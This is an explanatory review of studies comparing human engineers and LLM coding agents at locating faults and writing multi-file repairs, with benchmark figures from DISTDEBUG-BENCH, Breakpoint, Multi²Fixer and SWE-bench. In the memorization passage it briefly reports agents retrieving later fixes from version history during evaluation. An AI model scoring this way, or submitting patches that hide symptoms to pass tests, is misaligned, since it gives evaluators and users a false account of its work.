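Böhme, Soremekun and colleagues (2017), in *Where Is the Bug and How Is It Fixed?*, paid 12 people, 11 of them professional software engineers, to debug 27 real faults in two Unix programs, find and grep. The programs have 17,000 and 19,000 lines, and the participants didn't know the code. For each fault, they received a short bug report and a failing test, and had about 45 minutes to identify the faulty code, explain the failure and write a patch.

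Participants estimated that they spent an average of 32 minutes on diagnosis and 16 on the patch. Three of the four faults they found very hard to diagnose needed a change to only one line. In one of the four, the program crashed far from the code that had corrupted its memory. Cleve and Zeller cite early studies in which finding the root cause took 95% of the effort.

On average, about ten of the 12 participants gave essentially the same explanation for a fault. A typical explanation referred to three or four separate pieces of code, usually in different functions and files.

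The patches were less reliable. Of 290 patches, 282 passed the test that had originally failed, but only 182, or 63%, survived a code review by two of the researchers. The other 108 had these problems:

| Problem | Patches |
|---|---|
| Broke something that had worked before | 60 |
| Repaired only some cases of the fault | 22 |
| Hid the symptom and left the root cause | 19 |
| Changed something that should have been left alone, such as an outside library | 7 |

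Dividing by a hundred in the invoice module belongs in the third row. About one patch in 15 was of this kind, so engineers also make the mistake that people complain about in language models. But these engineers didn't know the code and worked under time pressure, so a team that maintains a program would probably do better. Only 12 of the 89 engineers Böhme and colleagues invited completed the work, so those 12 may not be typical.

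### What a coding agent does

Suppose an agent has to repair the shop. Its loop might run like this:

1. The surrounding software gives the model the issue, a written report that a €20 book produced an invoice for €2,000, along with a list of tools it can use.
2. The model requests a text search for a word such as "invoice" and receives the names of matching files and the matching lines.
3. It opens one or more of those files.
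4. It edits the code.
5. It runs the tests and reads the output.
6. If a test fails, it uses the output to choose another search, file or edit. Otherwise it submits the patch.

The stages correspond fairly closely to an engineer's:

| Stage | Engineer | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce | Follows the steps in the bug report | Runs a failing test, or writes one |
| Observe | Uses the program, reads code and logs | Reads search results, files and test output |
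| Hypothesise | Has an idea, usually without writing it down | May write a suspected cause in its chain of thought |
| Predict | Expects a certain value or behaviour | May write a prediction, but the loop doesn't require one |
| Experiment | Prints a value, changes an input | Can do the same, or can patch the code and see what happens |
| Revise | Refines or replaces the hypothesis | Chooses its next action with the latest result in its input |
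| Patch and retest | Edits the code and reruns the tests | Edits the code and reruns the tests |

An agent can go directly from reading a file to editing it, and use the patch to check its guess about the cause. This checks only one possible cause at a time, and the result is harder to interpret than a printed value. If the test still fails, the agent may have guessed the wrong cause, or found the right one and fixed it badly.

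In *DePro*, Parvez, Imran and Pallab (2026) compared GPT-5 with people in a simpler setting. They asked GPT-5 to correct 100 faulty programs that users had submitted to Codeforces, a programming competition website. When a correction failed, they showed the model the input that had caused the failure. GPT-5 needed an average of 1.8 attempts, compared with 3.68 for the original programmers.

The comparison favours the model, because the researchers chose programmers who had submitted several wrong answers. The problems may also have been in GPT-5's training data. Each program solves one self-contained exercise, so the results are weak evidence about faults that cross modules.

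Two competitive programmers also compared how the people and the model debugged. People tested extreme inputs, reasoned backwards from the error, or restructured their approach. GPT-5 tended to make small edits near the code the failing test pointed to. This was often quick, but GPT-5 sometimes repeated a failed repair or brought back an earlier error.

Parvez and colleagues then built DePro, a system that gives the model better experiments. GPT-5 writes a second program that is slow but simple, and DePro runs it and the faulty program on random inputs until their outputs differ. The model receives the input, the faulty output and the expected output, and writes a patch. DePro tests the patch the same way, repeating the process up to eight times. On 13 programs that had taken GPT-5 an average of four attempts, DePro reduced the number of attempts by 64% and corrected all 13.

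Some of this improvement would probably have happened anyway, because the researchers had selected programs on which the model had needed at least two attempts, and a second try might have gone better by luck. Still, DePro used the same model and added information about how the program failed.

### What an engineer knows and what an agent can repeat

An engineer who has worked on the shop for two years brings a mental model of it to each new fault. She may remember that someone was planning to store prices in cents. Much of this knowledge is not in the code. In the Microsoft study, Ko and colleagues found that coworkers were developers' most frequent source of information, and that design knowledge was usually only in coworkers' minds. Fifteen of the seventeen developers had to put off decisions because they lacked such knowledge. One said his team's specifications recorded its decisions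 but never the reasons for them.

A language model doesn't remember the shop from one task to the next unless the surrounding software saves notes and supplies them again. It can read the version history, which might explain the change to cents, but it can find out about a conversation that nobody wrote down only by asking someone, if its designers allow it to.

An agent has some advantages over an engineer. It can run an experiment at any hour and repeat it with little human attention. It can read a whole file in the time an engineer takes to scroll to the right line. It can also use bisection or delta debugging to automate the search for a bug's cause.

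An agent's trajectory also serves as a basic logbook. Ko, Myers and colleagues found that developers who returned to an unfinished task needed an average of 60 seconds to find the relevant code again. An agent avoids this search as long as the trajectory still fits in the model's input. But the trajectory also contains the agent's mistaken explanations, which can influence what it writes next.

### When looking ahead helps

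Debugging requires little planning ahead because each experiment provides new information. Planning just a few steps ahead causes problems only when experiments take a lot of time or compute, reveal little, or are badly chosen.

An inefficient search matters more when each experiment is slow. With eight suspects, testing one at a time instead of halving the list each time takes one and a half more runs on average. That adds a negligible 15 seconds if a run takes ten seconds, but three hours if a run takes two hours.

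The loss is greater when the failure is rare. Suppose the wrong price appears only when the shop bills its business customers at the end of the month. An engineer who records the price at one point in each billing run needs three months to find which of the eight stages is faulty. If she records it at all seven points between the stages, she will know after one run, but she has to anticipate what information she will need. Faults that involve several computers can require the same foresight because they may be hard to reproduce.

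Some experiments reveal little, even when they are quick to run. Delta debugging needed 470 tests on GDB mainly because most of them were unresolved, and grouping the changes helped far more than looking several tests ahead would have. A test that checks only the invoice can't distinguish the correct repair from the easy patch. Similarly, in the study by Böhme and colleagues, about 35% of the engineers' patches that passed the given test were wrong. In the invoice example, it does help to think one step past the invoice, to the card charge, and add a test for it.

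A bad choice of experiment often has little to do with planning depth. The developers who searched for "paint" could have planned ten searches ahead and still started in the wrong file, because they didn't know which parts of the program did what. An agent that searches for "invoice" and never opens the price module may lack the same knowledge.

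## Finding a fault in a different module from its symptom

An agent that never opens the faulty module can't find the fault, however carefully it reads the code around the symptom. Three 2026 studies looked at how often agents failed to open the faulty module in systems with many modules, and what they did instead.

### What a module boundary adds

When a fault and its symptom lie in different modules, the effect passes through one or more interfaces. Each module may look correct on its own. For example, a price module might return an amount in cents, and an invoice module might print that number as euros. An engineer or an agent has to read both modules to see the mismatch.

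This adds many places to look for the fault. A program with $n$ modules has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, which is 45 pairs for ten modules and 4,950 for a hundred. Most pairs never exchange anything, but an agent new to the code has to find out which ones do.

The evidence is also scattered. The code shows what each module can do, and the logs record some of what it did, but the value that passed between the modules may have existed only in the running program's memory. The parts of a distributed system run on several computers and exchange messages. Each computer keeps its own log, and the failure may depend on the order in which messages arrived.

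Finding a fault in a different module from its symptom doesn't necessarily require looking far ahead. An agent that can print the value at every interface can trace it back one step at a time. This is harder if the agent can't run the system or doesn't know which interface to look at.

### 120 incidents in distributed systems

*DISTDEBUG-BENCH* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 120 real failures, which developers have since repaired, from 11 distributed systems. The systems include Kafka, Kubernetes and Elasticsearch, and span five programming languages. For each failure, the agent receives the original report, any attached logs, and the code as it was before the repair. It has to name the lines that caused the failure but doesn't write a patch.

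Three people studied each repair separately, marked the smallest blocks of old code that contained the fault, and then resolved their disagreements. This produced 219 blocks with a median length of four lines. In 55 incidents the fault consists of more than one block, and in 29 it spans several files. The reports are often little help in finding the fault, since 82 don't name the faulty method and 75 have no usable stack trace (a list of the function calls in progress when the program crashed). Of the 45 usable traces, 26 start in a different component from the fault.

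The main score is block coverage, the share of the labelled blocks that the agent found, with a tolerance of five lines. Precision is the share of the blocks the agent named that are correct. If a fault has two blocks and the agent names three, one of them correctly, its coverage is 50% and its precision is 33%.

Jiang and colleagues tested 13 models with Mini-SWE-Agent, a minimal harness (the software that runs the model in a loop and carries out its actions). They also tested two of the models with Codex CLI and OpenCode, two fuller coding agents. They ran each combination of model and harness three times on every incident.

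| Model | Harness | Faulty files found | Faulty blocks found | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Mini-SWE-Agent | 86.1% | 72.6% | 46.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Mini-SWE-Agent | 84.5% | 71.8% | 49.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | Mini-SWE-Agent | 86.2% | 70.0% | 37.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | Mini-SWE-Agent | 81.0% | 66.6% | 41.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Mini-SWE-Agent | 79.2% | 62.0% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Mini-SWE-Agent | 76.7% | 59.5% | 45.5% |
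| GPT-5.2-Codex | OpenCode | 69.4% | 51.4% | 49.3% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Codex CLI | 65.7% | 49.9% | 52.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Mini-SWE-Agent | 67.7% | 50.8% | 54.5% |
| o4-mini | Mini-SWE-Agent | 64.2% | 42.1% | 37.3% |
| o4-mini | Codex CLI | 56.5% | 35.9% | 35.5% |
| o4-mini | OpenCode | 55.0% | 35.1% | 40.5% |

The other five models scored between 54.8% and 63.2% on blocks. The top three are too close to rank with 120 incidents. Astra missed about 14% of the faulty files and 27% of the faulty blocks, so roughly half of the blocks it missed were in files it had correctly identified. The harness also affected scores. GPT-5.2-Codex scored almost ten points higher with Mini-SWE-Agent than with Codex CLI, partly because it named more blocks per answer.

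An agent can score zero even when it understands the failure. Jiang and colleagues checked 20 zero-scoring answers from GPT-5.4. Sixteen were wrong or incomplete, and four explained the whole failure but blamed a different place where a developer could have stopped it. In a wider check, two AI reviewers agreed that 4.5% of the missed blocks were really correct, and counting those blocks as correct would add about two points to the scores.

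The agents did much better when the report named the faulty method. On incidents without a stack trace, Astra's coverage was 94.8% when the report named the method and 65.6% when it didn't mention the method, its file or its class. Of the 17 combinations of model and harness, 12 scored below 40% on the seven incidents where the report left out all three and the stack trace started in another component.

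The distance between crash and fault seems to matter less than these clues. When the report named the method, GPT-5.4 found 65% of the faulty lines if the crash was near the fault and 66% if it was in another component. When the report didn't name the method and the crash was in another component, GPT-5.4 found 15%. Each group contains only seven to 12 incidents, and naming the method reveals much of the answer. Still, the result suggests that faults in other components are hard to find mainly because the agent doesn't know where to look.

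Since the incidents are public, a model might have memorized the repair. In early runs, GPT-5.4 attempts often contained the original issue number, and the researchers found agents retrieving later repairs from the version history. They removed the later history and reran the affected attempts. On 66 incidents whose reports didn't reveal the file or function, GPT-5.4 named 21% of the faulty functions from the report alone and 47% with access to the code. Reading the code clearly helped, though the test can't rule out some memorization.

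### One incident, two attempts

ZooKeeper is a program that keeps a small set of shared data identical on several servers. One server leads, and a majority of the servers has to agree on each change. Every server holds the data in memory and records changes in a log on disk.

To make the election of a new leader faster, a developer had changed ZooKeeper so that servers kept their data in memory during the election. A later report, number 2845, describes what could go wrong with three servers, A, B and C:

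1. C is the leader and writes a change, T1, to its log. A and B restart before they receive it.
2. A and B form a new majority without T1.
3. C rejoins. The data it kept in memory doesn't reflect T1, so the servers find no difference to correct.
4. C restarts later, replays its log and applies T1. It now holds an item that A and B don't have.

The report is mostly about elections and synchronisation, whose code is in the `server/quorum` directory. The labelled fault is one directory up, in `ZooKeeperServer.java`, where the function that shuts a server down left the old data in place.

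GPT-5.3-Codex found the fault in one of two attempts. In both, it began by searching for terms from the report about the retained database. In the failed attempt, it then read the synchronisation code and produced a coherent explanation that missed the shutdown function. In the successful one, it also searched for "clear" and "shutdown" and opened that function.

The step that made the difference was realizing that if data survives when it shouldn't, some code should have cleared it. The agent can then search for that code. This doesn't take a long plan, but the agent does have to consider what happened before the code it is reading ran.

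(The paper prints two versions of the label for this incident. The longer one includes a second block inside the quorum directory, so the first attempt may have been closer than its score suggests.)

In a second ZooKeeper incident, success depended on an even smaller choice, how to search one log. Successful and failed runs both read this log early, and it contained the decisive error message. The successful runs searched it for "Exception", while the failed ones searched for messages about elections or looked at particular lines.

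### Recovering from a wrong start

Jiang and colleagues use the term "tunnel vision" for this early commitment to a plausible local explanation. To measure it, they checked 124 runs to see whether the files in the final answer were among the first two source files the agent had opened. In 26 runs, none of the answer's files were among those two, and they count these runs as late recoveries. Only nine of the 80 successful runs were late recoveries, so they conclude that agents rarely revise their first hypothesis.

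The numbers support a weaker claim. If nine of the 26 late recoveries came from successful runs, the other 17 came from the 44 failed runs. So in 39% of the failed runs, the agent left its first two files but ended up somewhere else that was also wrong. The low figure for successful runs may partly reflect easy incidents, in which the report leads straight to the right file, so the agent has nothing to recover from.

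The recovery rate depends on how many runs started in the wrong place, which the paper doesn't report. Even if all 44 failed runs started there, agents recovered in at least nine of 53 cases, or 17%. Most runs (103 of 124) used OpenCode, which the main comparison paired only with GPT-5.2-Codex and o4-mini, so newer models might recover more often.

A calculation with invented numbers shows what better recovery could be worth. Let $a$ be the chance that the first search area is right, $b$ the chance of then finding the cause, and $r$ the chance of finding it after a wrong start. The overall success rate is

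$$S = ab + (1-a)r$$

Suppose an agent starts its search in the right part of the code 60% of the time, and succeeds in 70% of those cases. If it recovers from a wrong start 5% of the time, it succeeds 44% of the time overall. Raising the recovery rate to 50% raises overall success to 62%. Leaving the recovery rate at 5% but starting in the right place 88% of the time gives the same result. A tool that points the agent to the right part of the code could therefore help as much as making the agent more likely to recover from a wrong start.

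Repeated attempts help only modestly. Taking the best of three attempts at each incident, as judged against the correct answers, raises GPT-5.4's coverage from 66.6% to 73.7% and Astra's from 72.6% to 76.5%. Most misses therefore occur in all three attempts. One likely reason is that the attempts tend to start in the same place. GPT-5.4's first source file differed between attempts on only 29 of the 120 incidents.

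Deliberately varying the starting points might work better. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) describes several agents that examine the same evidence with different methods, plus one that separately checks the cause the person reporting the failure suspected. On 12 incidents in autonomous heavy vehicles, the group included the faulty file in its top three suggestions ten times, compared with eight for a single agent. A difference of two incidents is weak evidence, and the group cost more to run.

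A wrong diagnosis can also be worse than none. In a small test on six incidents, Jiang and colleagues compared how an agent wrote repairs with and without a diagnosis. The agent edited a faulty block in 9 of 18 attempts when it had a good diagnosis, 2 of 18 when it had none, and 0 of 18 when it had a bad one.

### The right service, but only part of the story

An agent may also name the faulty module without knowing how the fault caused the symptom. In *Beyond Fault Localization*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied this in microservices, which are modules that run as separate programs and call each other over a network. Their main test used 500 incidents in a train-booking system built for research. The agents could query logs, measurements such as memory use, and traces, which record the calls between services.

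The researchers ran nine agent designs with Qwen3.5-Plus and repeated one of them with Claude Sonnet 4.6, for 5,000 trajectories in total. For each incident they also worked out which services the fault had affected and how it had spread from one to the next. They compared this with the agent's account using the F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,|X \cap X^*|}{|X| + |X^*|}$$

$X$ is the agent's set and $X^*$ is the correct one. They calculated the score separately for the services and the links between them. Suppose a fault spreads from A to B to C to D, and the agent says that A affected the other three directly. The agent scores 1 for services because it named all four, but 0.33 for links because only one of its three links is right.

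No agent averaged more than 0.67 for links on the incidents it diagnosed correctly. The best agent, a general research agent named ThinkDepth.ai, identified a faulty service in 90.0% of incidents with Sonnet and 79.2% with Qwen, but its link scores on those incidents were almost the same, 0.67 and 0.66. An engineer who gets such an answer can't easily tell whether the agent traced the fault or guessed well. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) also describes correct diagnoses that rest on incomplete evidence.

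Lu and colleagues also grouped the incidents by the number of links between the fault and the service that raised the alarm, which comes close to a direct test of the "two or three steps" claim. The table shows how often ThinkDepth.ai named a faulty service:

| Model | 2 links | 3 links | 4 links | 5 links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 85.5% | 82.0% | 66.0% | 57.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.2% | 88.6% | 96.8% | 85.7% |

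Qwen fits the claim fairly well, since its accuracy drops after three links. Sonnet doesn't fit it at all, although it ran in the same agent and had the same data. (The percentages for five links imply only about 21 incidents.)

The two models also investigated differently. Sonnet acted on relevant evidence from its previous query in 54.3% of its steps, and Qwen in 24.9%. Sonnet checked the memory, processor or other resources of a named service in 82.8% of its trajectories, and Qwen in 16.6%. Failed runs were longer on average than successful ones, so neither model failed because it gave up too soon.

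### Three kinds of failure

Two of the researchers read all 154 failed ThinkDepth.ai trajectories and sorted the problems into three families: evidence that the agent never collected, evidence that it misread, and conclusions that the evidence didn't support. These are some of the most common problems, with the share of failed trajectories that contained each:

| Family | Problem | Sonnet | Qwen |
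|---|---|---|---|
| Not collected | Never tested the link it claimed between two services | 54% | 68% |
| Not collected | Never checked the resources of a named service | 34% | 64% |
| Not collected | Never compared the data with a healthy period | 26% | 52% |
| Misread | Got the meaning of a measurement wrong, for example by confusing the calling service with the one it called | 86% | 62% |
| Misread | Blamed the service with the most striking symptoms | 42% | 33% |
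| Misread | Took silence or missing data as a sign of health | 30% | 44% |
| Unsupported | Invented a state that wasn't among the permitted answers | 82% | 20% |
| Unsupported | Kept an early hypothesis despite conflicting evidence | 28% | 35% |

Sticking with an early hypothesis for too long was a problem in about a third of the failures, and several kinds of missing or misread evidence were more common. But most trajectories contained more than one problem, and the percentages don't show which problem caused the wrong answer.

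Lu and colleagues used this list to build DiagGuard, which adds two parts to an existing agent, neither of which has access to the correct answer. Before the agent's first query, the Grounder gives it a summary of the available data. The Verifier gives the agent a warning at the start about evidence that agents often skip or misread, and later prompts it to check its draft answer against what it has found.

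In one incident, a disk fault on a storage machine slowed the services that depended on it. The original agent never looked at the storage machines and blamed an advertising service that was always noisy. With DiagGuard, the agent checked the machines and found the fault.

DiagGuard raised accuracy in all 14 combinations of agent, model and dataset, by between 3.5 and 35.1 percentage points. Both extremes come from a set of 57 incidents, where they amount to two and 20 extra correct answers. The largest gain went to an agent that had been right only 3.5% of the time. A test on 400 other incidents, repeated five times, is more reliable:

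| Version of ThinkDepth.ai, using Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | Correct service | Cost per incident |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 43.5% | $0.09 |
| With the Verifier | 47.6% | $0.17 |
| With the Grounder | 48.0% | $0.10 |
| With both | 52.5% | $0.16 |

Extra computation alone can't explain the gains, because the version with only the Verifier used the most tokens and gained the least. The additions helped more with collecting evidence than with interpreting it. On the 57 incidents, the share of runs that misread what a measurement meant didn't fall (11.8% before and 13.6% after).

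### Anchoring and stalled reasoning in smaller models

In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) tried to separate a model's reasoning from its ability to search through data. They gave the models a prepared list of alerts and either a map of the system or simple tools for exploring the map. They ran 48,000 diagnoses on two cloud systems with six open models: Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 3 4B and 32B, Command R+, and a 70-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. These are much weaker than the top models in the distributed-systems test.

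Even when models had three guesses, the best result for naming both the faulty component and the type of fault was 36% on one system and 9% on the other. GPT-5 checked 3,073 of the written traces for 16 kinds of reasoning failure. Four kinds were associated with clearly worse results: fixing on one hypothesis too early (anchoring), repeating steps without progress, choosing evidence arbitrarily, and failing to revise a belief that later evidence contradicted. When one of these was present, a correct answer was at least 45% less likely. This doesn't prove that these failures caused the wrong answers, since a hard incident could cause both.

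Writing a plan first didn't help. On the easier system, Qwen 3 32B scored 36% when it saw everything at once, 35% when it investigated step by step, and 30% when it planned the investigation first. The 4B version hit step limits or other errors in 87% of its planned runs, so the complaint that models can't sustain a long procedure is accurate for models this small.

### Planning, search or evidence

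None of these studies measures a planning limit directly, because none varied how far ahead an agent looks while keeping its evidence the same. The comparison by number of links comes closest, and there the limit applied to one model but not the other.

*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a stronger reason to look elsewhere. It compares five published agents, which fix part of the investigation in advance, with three simple harnesses, which leave those choices to the model. On 90 incidents from eight public datasets, averaged over three mid-tier models, the simple harnesses ranked a true root cause first in 65–77% of cases, compared with 16–53% for the published agents. One published agent never saw the logs when its built-in procedure had no step for reading them.

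The weakest of the simple harnesses called the model once, with no searching, and gave it the measurements that had changed, summaries of the logs, and a map of the system. It still beat the best published agent by 12 points. Once a program had gathered the relevant evidence, a model could often work out the cause without planning an investigation.

Bi and colleagues also raised the reasoning effort of two models. This changed accuracy by a few points at most and took up to seven times as long. If agents failed mainly because they didn't think far enough ahead, more reasoning should have helped more. (It isn't a perfect test, because a longer chain of thought doesn't always look further ahead.)

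Poor search and missing or misread evidence are therefore the best-supported explanations. Failure to revise is also well documented, but mostly through correlations and individual traces. It is harder to say how much the lack of runtime evidence contributes, because Jiang and colleagues told their agents to avoid long-running tests, and nobody has run the same agents on the same incidents with a working copy of the system.

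We also don't know how well engineers would do, because none of these studies reports a score for people diagnosing the same incidents. The people who labelled the distributed-systems faults could see the repair, yet on 51 incidents where their separate labels survive, they matched each other's blocks only about 86% of the time, so an excellent engineer might not score 100% either. In *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (Jansson, Strandberg and colleagues, 2026), six practitioners at the network equipment company Westermo rated AI reports on two real test failures, but the ratings only measure how useful the reports seemed.

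The same incidents may be hard for both developers and models. GPT-5.4 tended to score lower on faults that had taken developers longer to resolve, although the correlation was weak (−0.24). The programmers who searched for "paint" also made much the same mistake as the agent that stayed in the quorum directory.

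## Making one repair across several files

An agent that has found the root cause still has to write the patch, and some patches need changes in several places. For example, if the online shop's switch to cents was deliberate, the agent has to update every module that uses the price: the discount rules, the order total, the invoice, the card charge and the refunds. If it updates only the first four, the shop appears to work until a customer returns a €20 book and is refunded €2,000.

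### Why several edits are harder than one

If a repair takes five independent edits, their success rates multiply, as they do in a long sequence of steps. An agent that gets each edit right 90% of the time gets all five right $0.9^5$, or 59%, of the time. To get all five right 90% of the time, it would need to get each one right about 98% of the time.

The edits in one repair are rarely independent, though. An agent that understands the switch to cents will probably get all five right, and one that misunderstands it may get all five wrong. If the errors always occur together, the agent succeeds 90% of the time. If they never do, each edit spoils a different 10% of the attempts, and only half succeed. So an accuracy of 90% per edit only narrows the overall rate to a range:

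$$1 - 5 \times 0.1 \;\le\; P(\text{all five right}) \;\le\; 0.9$$

Even this range depends on each edit being right or wrong on its own, which isn't always true. The agent could fix the bug either by changing the price module back to euros or by keeping the cents and converting them wherever another module needs euros. But if it changes the price module back and also divides by a hundred in the invoice module, the invoice shows €0.20 instead of €20, although each edit belongs to a valid repair.

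In *Multi²Fixer*, Hu, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied developers' repairs in Defects4J, a collection of 835 faults from Java projects, and described three ways in which edits depend on one another. Some repairs make a similar change in several places, such as adding a check for a missing value to two objects. In others, one edit creates something that another edit uses, such as a new function for opening a file. Sometimes one edit requires others. For example, if a developer changes the inputs a function takes, every call to that function has to change too.

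A compiler can catch some missed edits. *Beyond Accuracy* (Nashid, Ding and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patch that changes a function's inputs but misses one of the calls, so the program no longer compiles. The error message usually tells the agent where the missing edit belongs. An edit missed in a switch from euros to cents produces no such message, because both amounts are numbers.

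Hu and colleagues point out that running the tests after each edit may reveal little partway through a repair, because the remaining faults can hide the edit's effect. An agent that has correctly updated three of five modules that need changes might see the same test fail, conclude that its edits were wrong, and undo them.

### Damaging several functions at once

Researchers can test whether the number of edits matters by varying it. *Breakpoint* (Hariharan, Girit and colleagues, 2025) did this by damaging functions in 30 popular Python projects whose tests had all passed. Each of its 930 tasks had at least five failing tests, and the agent had to make every test pass again.

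In some tasks, a function's body had been deleted, and the agent was told which function to rewrite. In others, o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, had inserted a subtle bug, and the agent saw only which tests failed.

For the deleted functions, they compared two sources of difficulty. One was the length of the function in lines. The other was how closely the rest of the program depends on it, which they measured as

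$$H(f) = \sum_{f' \ne f} \frac{1}{\text{dist}(f', f)}$$

Here $\text{dist}(f', f)$ is the number of calls on the shortest route from another function $f'$ to the deleted function $f$. If two functions call $f$ directly and three others reach it through one intermediate function, the score is $2 \times 1 + 3 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 3.5$.

Greater length and higher $H$ both made the tasks harder, but length mattered more. An increase of one standard deviation in length cut the odds of success by about 55%, compared with about 20% for the same increase in $H$. Once the statistical model included length, adding $H$ improved its fit only from 0.216 to 0.221. When the agent had a single known function to rewrite, the difficulty therefore came mainly from the function itself and less from its connections to the rest of the program.

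Hariharan and colleagues varied the number of repairs by planting bugs in several functions that were at most four calls apart. They gave o4-mini 32 tool calls and eight chances to submit code. Its success rate dropped sharply as the number of damaged functions rose, and it solved none of the tasks with four. On the easiest tasks with one damaged function, the best models reached a 55% success rate. The models in the study, which also included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, were current in early 2025, so o4-mini's failure on the four-function tasks doesn't establish a limit for 2026 models.

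The result doesn't show that the models had trouble coordinating edits. If an agent has a 55% chance of repairing each function, by the product rule it would complete four independent repairs only 9% of the time, and 55% was the rate on the easiest tasks. The agent also had eight submissions regardless of how many functions were damaged. Each submission replaced one function, so four repairs took at least four of the eight.

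The task also differs from the switch to cents because its four planted bugs are separate faults, and the agent has to find and understand each one. The switch to cents is a single fault that needs five edits, so the agent can understand it once and use what it learned in all five places.

Finding the damage was a large part of the problem. When models had to search for a planted bug, they completed the repair in 59–92% of the cases where they identified a damaged function, depending on the model.

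Feedback and reasoning helped with different kinds of tasks. When o4-mini was allowed 32 tool calls and eight submissions, rather than eight tool calls and two submissions, the tasks it solved tended to involve functions with more connections (an effect of 0.49 standard deviations) but only slightly longer ones (0.15). Compared with GPT-4o, an older model that doesn't write a long chain of thought, o4-mini solved tasks with longer functions but not more connected ones. For faults that affect many parts of a program, more chances to look and test seem to have helped more than better reasoning did. If the difficulty came mainly from shallow planning, better reasoning should have helped more.

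Breakpoint varies the number of damaged functions, not the number of files they are in. Several of them may be in the same file, so the experiment can't show whether crossing a file boundary adds difficulty of its own.

### When the agent knows where to edit

Hu and colleagues told their system which functions were faulty, which removed much of the search problem. The system makes one edit at a time. A coordinator agent chooses where to edit next, several other agents propose versions of that edit, and the coordinator picks the version that best fits the edits it has already accepted. A person compared each patch that passed the tests with the developers' own repair.

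| Model | Correct repairs, faults in one function | Correct repairs, all other faults |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 264 of 483 (55%) | 62 of 352 (18%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 335 of 483 (69%) | 85 of 352 (24%) |

Since the system knew the locations, poor search can't explain most of this gap. The need to coordinate edits might, but it isn't the only possible reason. Three independent edits at 55% each would all be right 17% of the time, which is close to the 18% that GPT-3.5 achieved. (This is only a rough comparison, because the number of edits varies from fault to fault.)

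One of the faults was in Mockito, a tool that creates stand-in objects for tests. Users could ask for an object that can be saved to disk or one with extra capabilities, but not both, because one setting overwrote the other. The repair needs coordinated edits in two files. One edit records the request to make the object saveable, and the other reads that record when Mockito builds the object. GPT-3.5 failed to write this repair in five attempts, but when it was shown the developers' patch among its own failed ones, it picked the developers' patch as the correct one.

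Newer agents do much better on faults of this kind. Nashid and colleagues tested four coding agents on 404 Java and Python faults that each needed edits in at least two separate places. Claude Code's patches passed all the tests for 92.8% of the faults, and Qwen Code's for 27.0%. Because the agents differed so much on the same faults, the need for several edits can't alone determine whether a repair succeeds.

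The study also recorded whether each patch changed every file that the developers had changed. Codex did best, changing all of those files for 304 faults (75.3%). Claude Code's patches passed the tests for 375 faults, so for at least 71 faults they passed without changing every file the developers had changed.

Some of these 71 patches may be good repairs that need fewer files. In others, the tests may not have checked the part that was missing. Nashid and colleagues relied on tests alone. In the study by Hu and colleagues, 86 of the 412 GPT-3.5 patches that passed the tests were wrong, so the 92.8% is probably somewhat too high. The 71 cases also show that the number of files changed depends on the repair as well as the fault.

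To see which repairs were hardest, Nashid and colleagues measured how much the edits in the developers' patch differ from one another:

$$\text{Div}(P) = \ln(n) \times \text{average dissimilarity over all pairs of edits}$$

Here $n$ is the number of edits in patch $P$. The dissimilarity of two edits depends on their wording, their grammatical structure and whether they are in the same file. If the average dissimilarity is 0.5, a patch with two edits scores 0.35 and a patch with five scores 0.80. The researchers also sorted the patches by how widely the edits were spread, from a single function or class to distant parts of the project.

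Accuracy fell as the edits became less alike and more spread out. When the edits were very different, the agents could fail to fix a fault even if the edits were close together. This fits the idea that repeating a similar change in five files is easier than making two different changes in one file.

Failed attempts used between 33% and 440% more input tokens than successful ones, depending on the agent, so most of the failures didn't come from giving up early. In the two main failure patterns, the agent either changed a lot of code without testing it or kept exploring without changing anything. A tool that gave Gemini CLI, Google's agent, more information about the project improved its repair accuracy by about 21%, mainly because the agent then found more of the right files.

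### SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

Much of what people say about coding agents is based on SWE-bench, a set of real issues from GitHub. The agent receives the issue and the code as it was before the repair. Its patch succeeds if it passes hidden tests for the issue and doesn't break any existing tests. For SWE-bench Verified, people selected 500 tasks with clear descriptions and reliable tests from 12 Python projects. SWE-bench Pro, released in 2025, is meant to contain longer tasks, 731 of which are public.

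*Exploration Structure in LLM Agents for Multi-File Change Localization* (Fattha, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers' patch changes more than one file in 14% of the Verified tasks and 86% of the public Pro tasks. A high score on Verified is therefore weak evidence that a model can make repairs that span several files.

A repair that spans several files may include only one difficult edit. In a typical case, the patch changes the code that handles a command, the library behind it, and sometimes the user documentation. When Fattha and colleagues asked agents to list the files that needed changes for 105 such issues, the agents mostly missed documentation and files that didn't exist yet, but were much better at finding existing source files. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, scored 0.20 out of 1 without access to the code and 0.70 when it could search the project step by step.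 Adding specialised agents for different parts of the project didn't improve on this search.

The best score on Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Even if the later system solved every single-file task, which would account for 14 percentage points, it must also have solved a large share of the others:

$$\frac{80.3 - 14}{86} \approx 77\%$$

The same calculation for the earlier score gives a minimum of only 11%. If the scores are sound, having to edit several files was not a lasting barrier.

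In 2026, OpenAI audited both sets and found reasons to doubt the scores. In February, it published a review of 138 Verified tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions, and models had seen some of the tasks in training, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI then stopped reporting scores on Verified. It also found many defective tasks in Pro. A faulty test can fail a good patch, and a model that remembers the repair can pass without working it out, so the 77% could be too low or too high.

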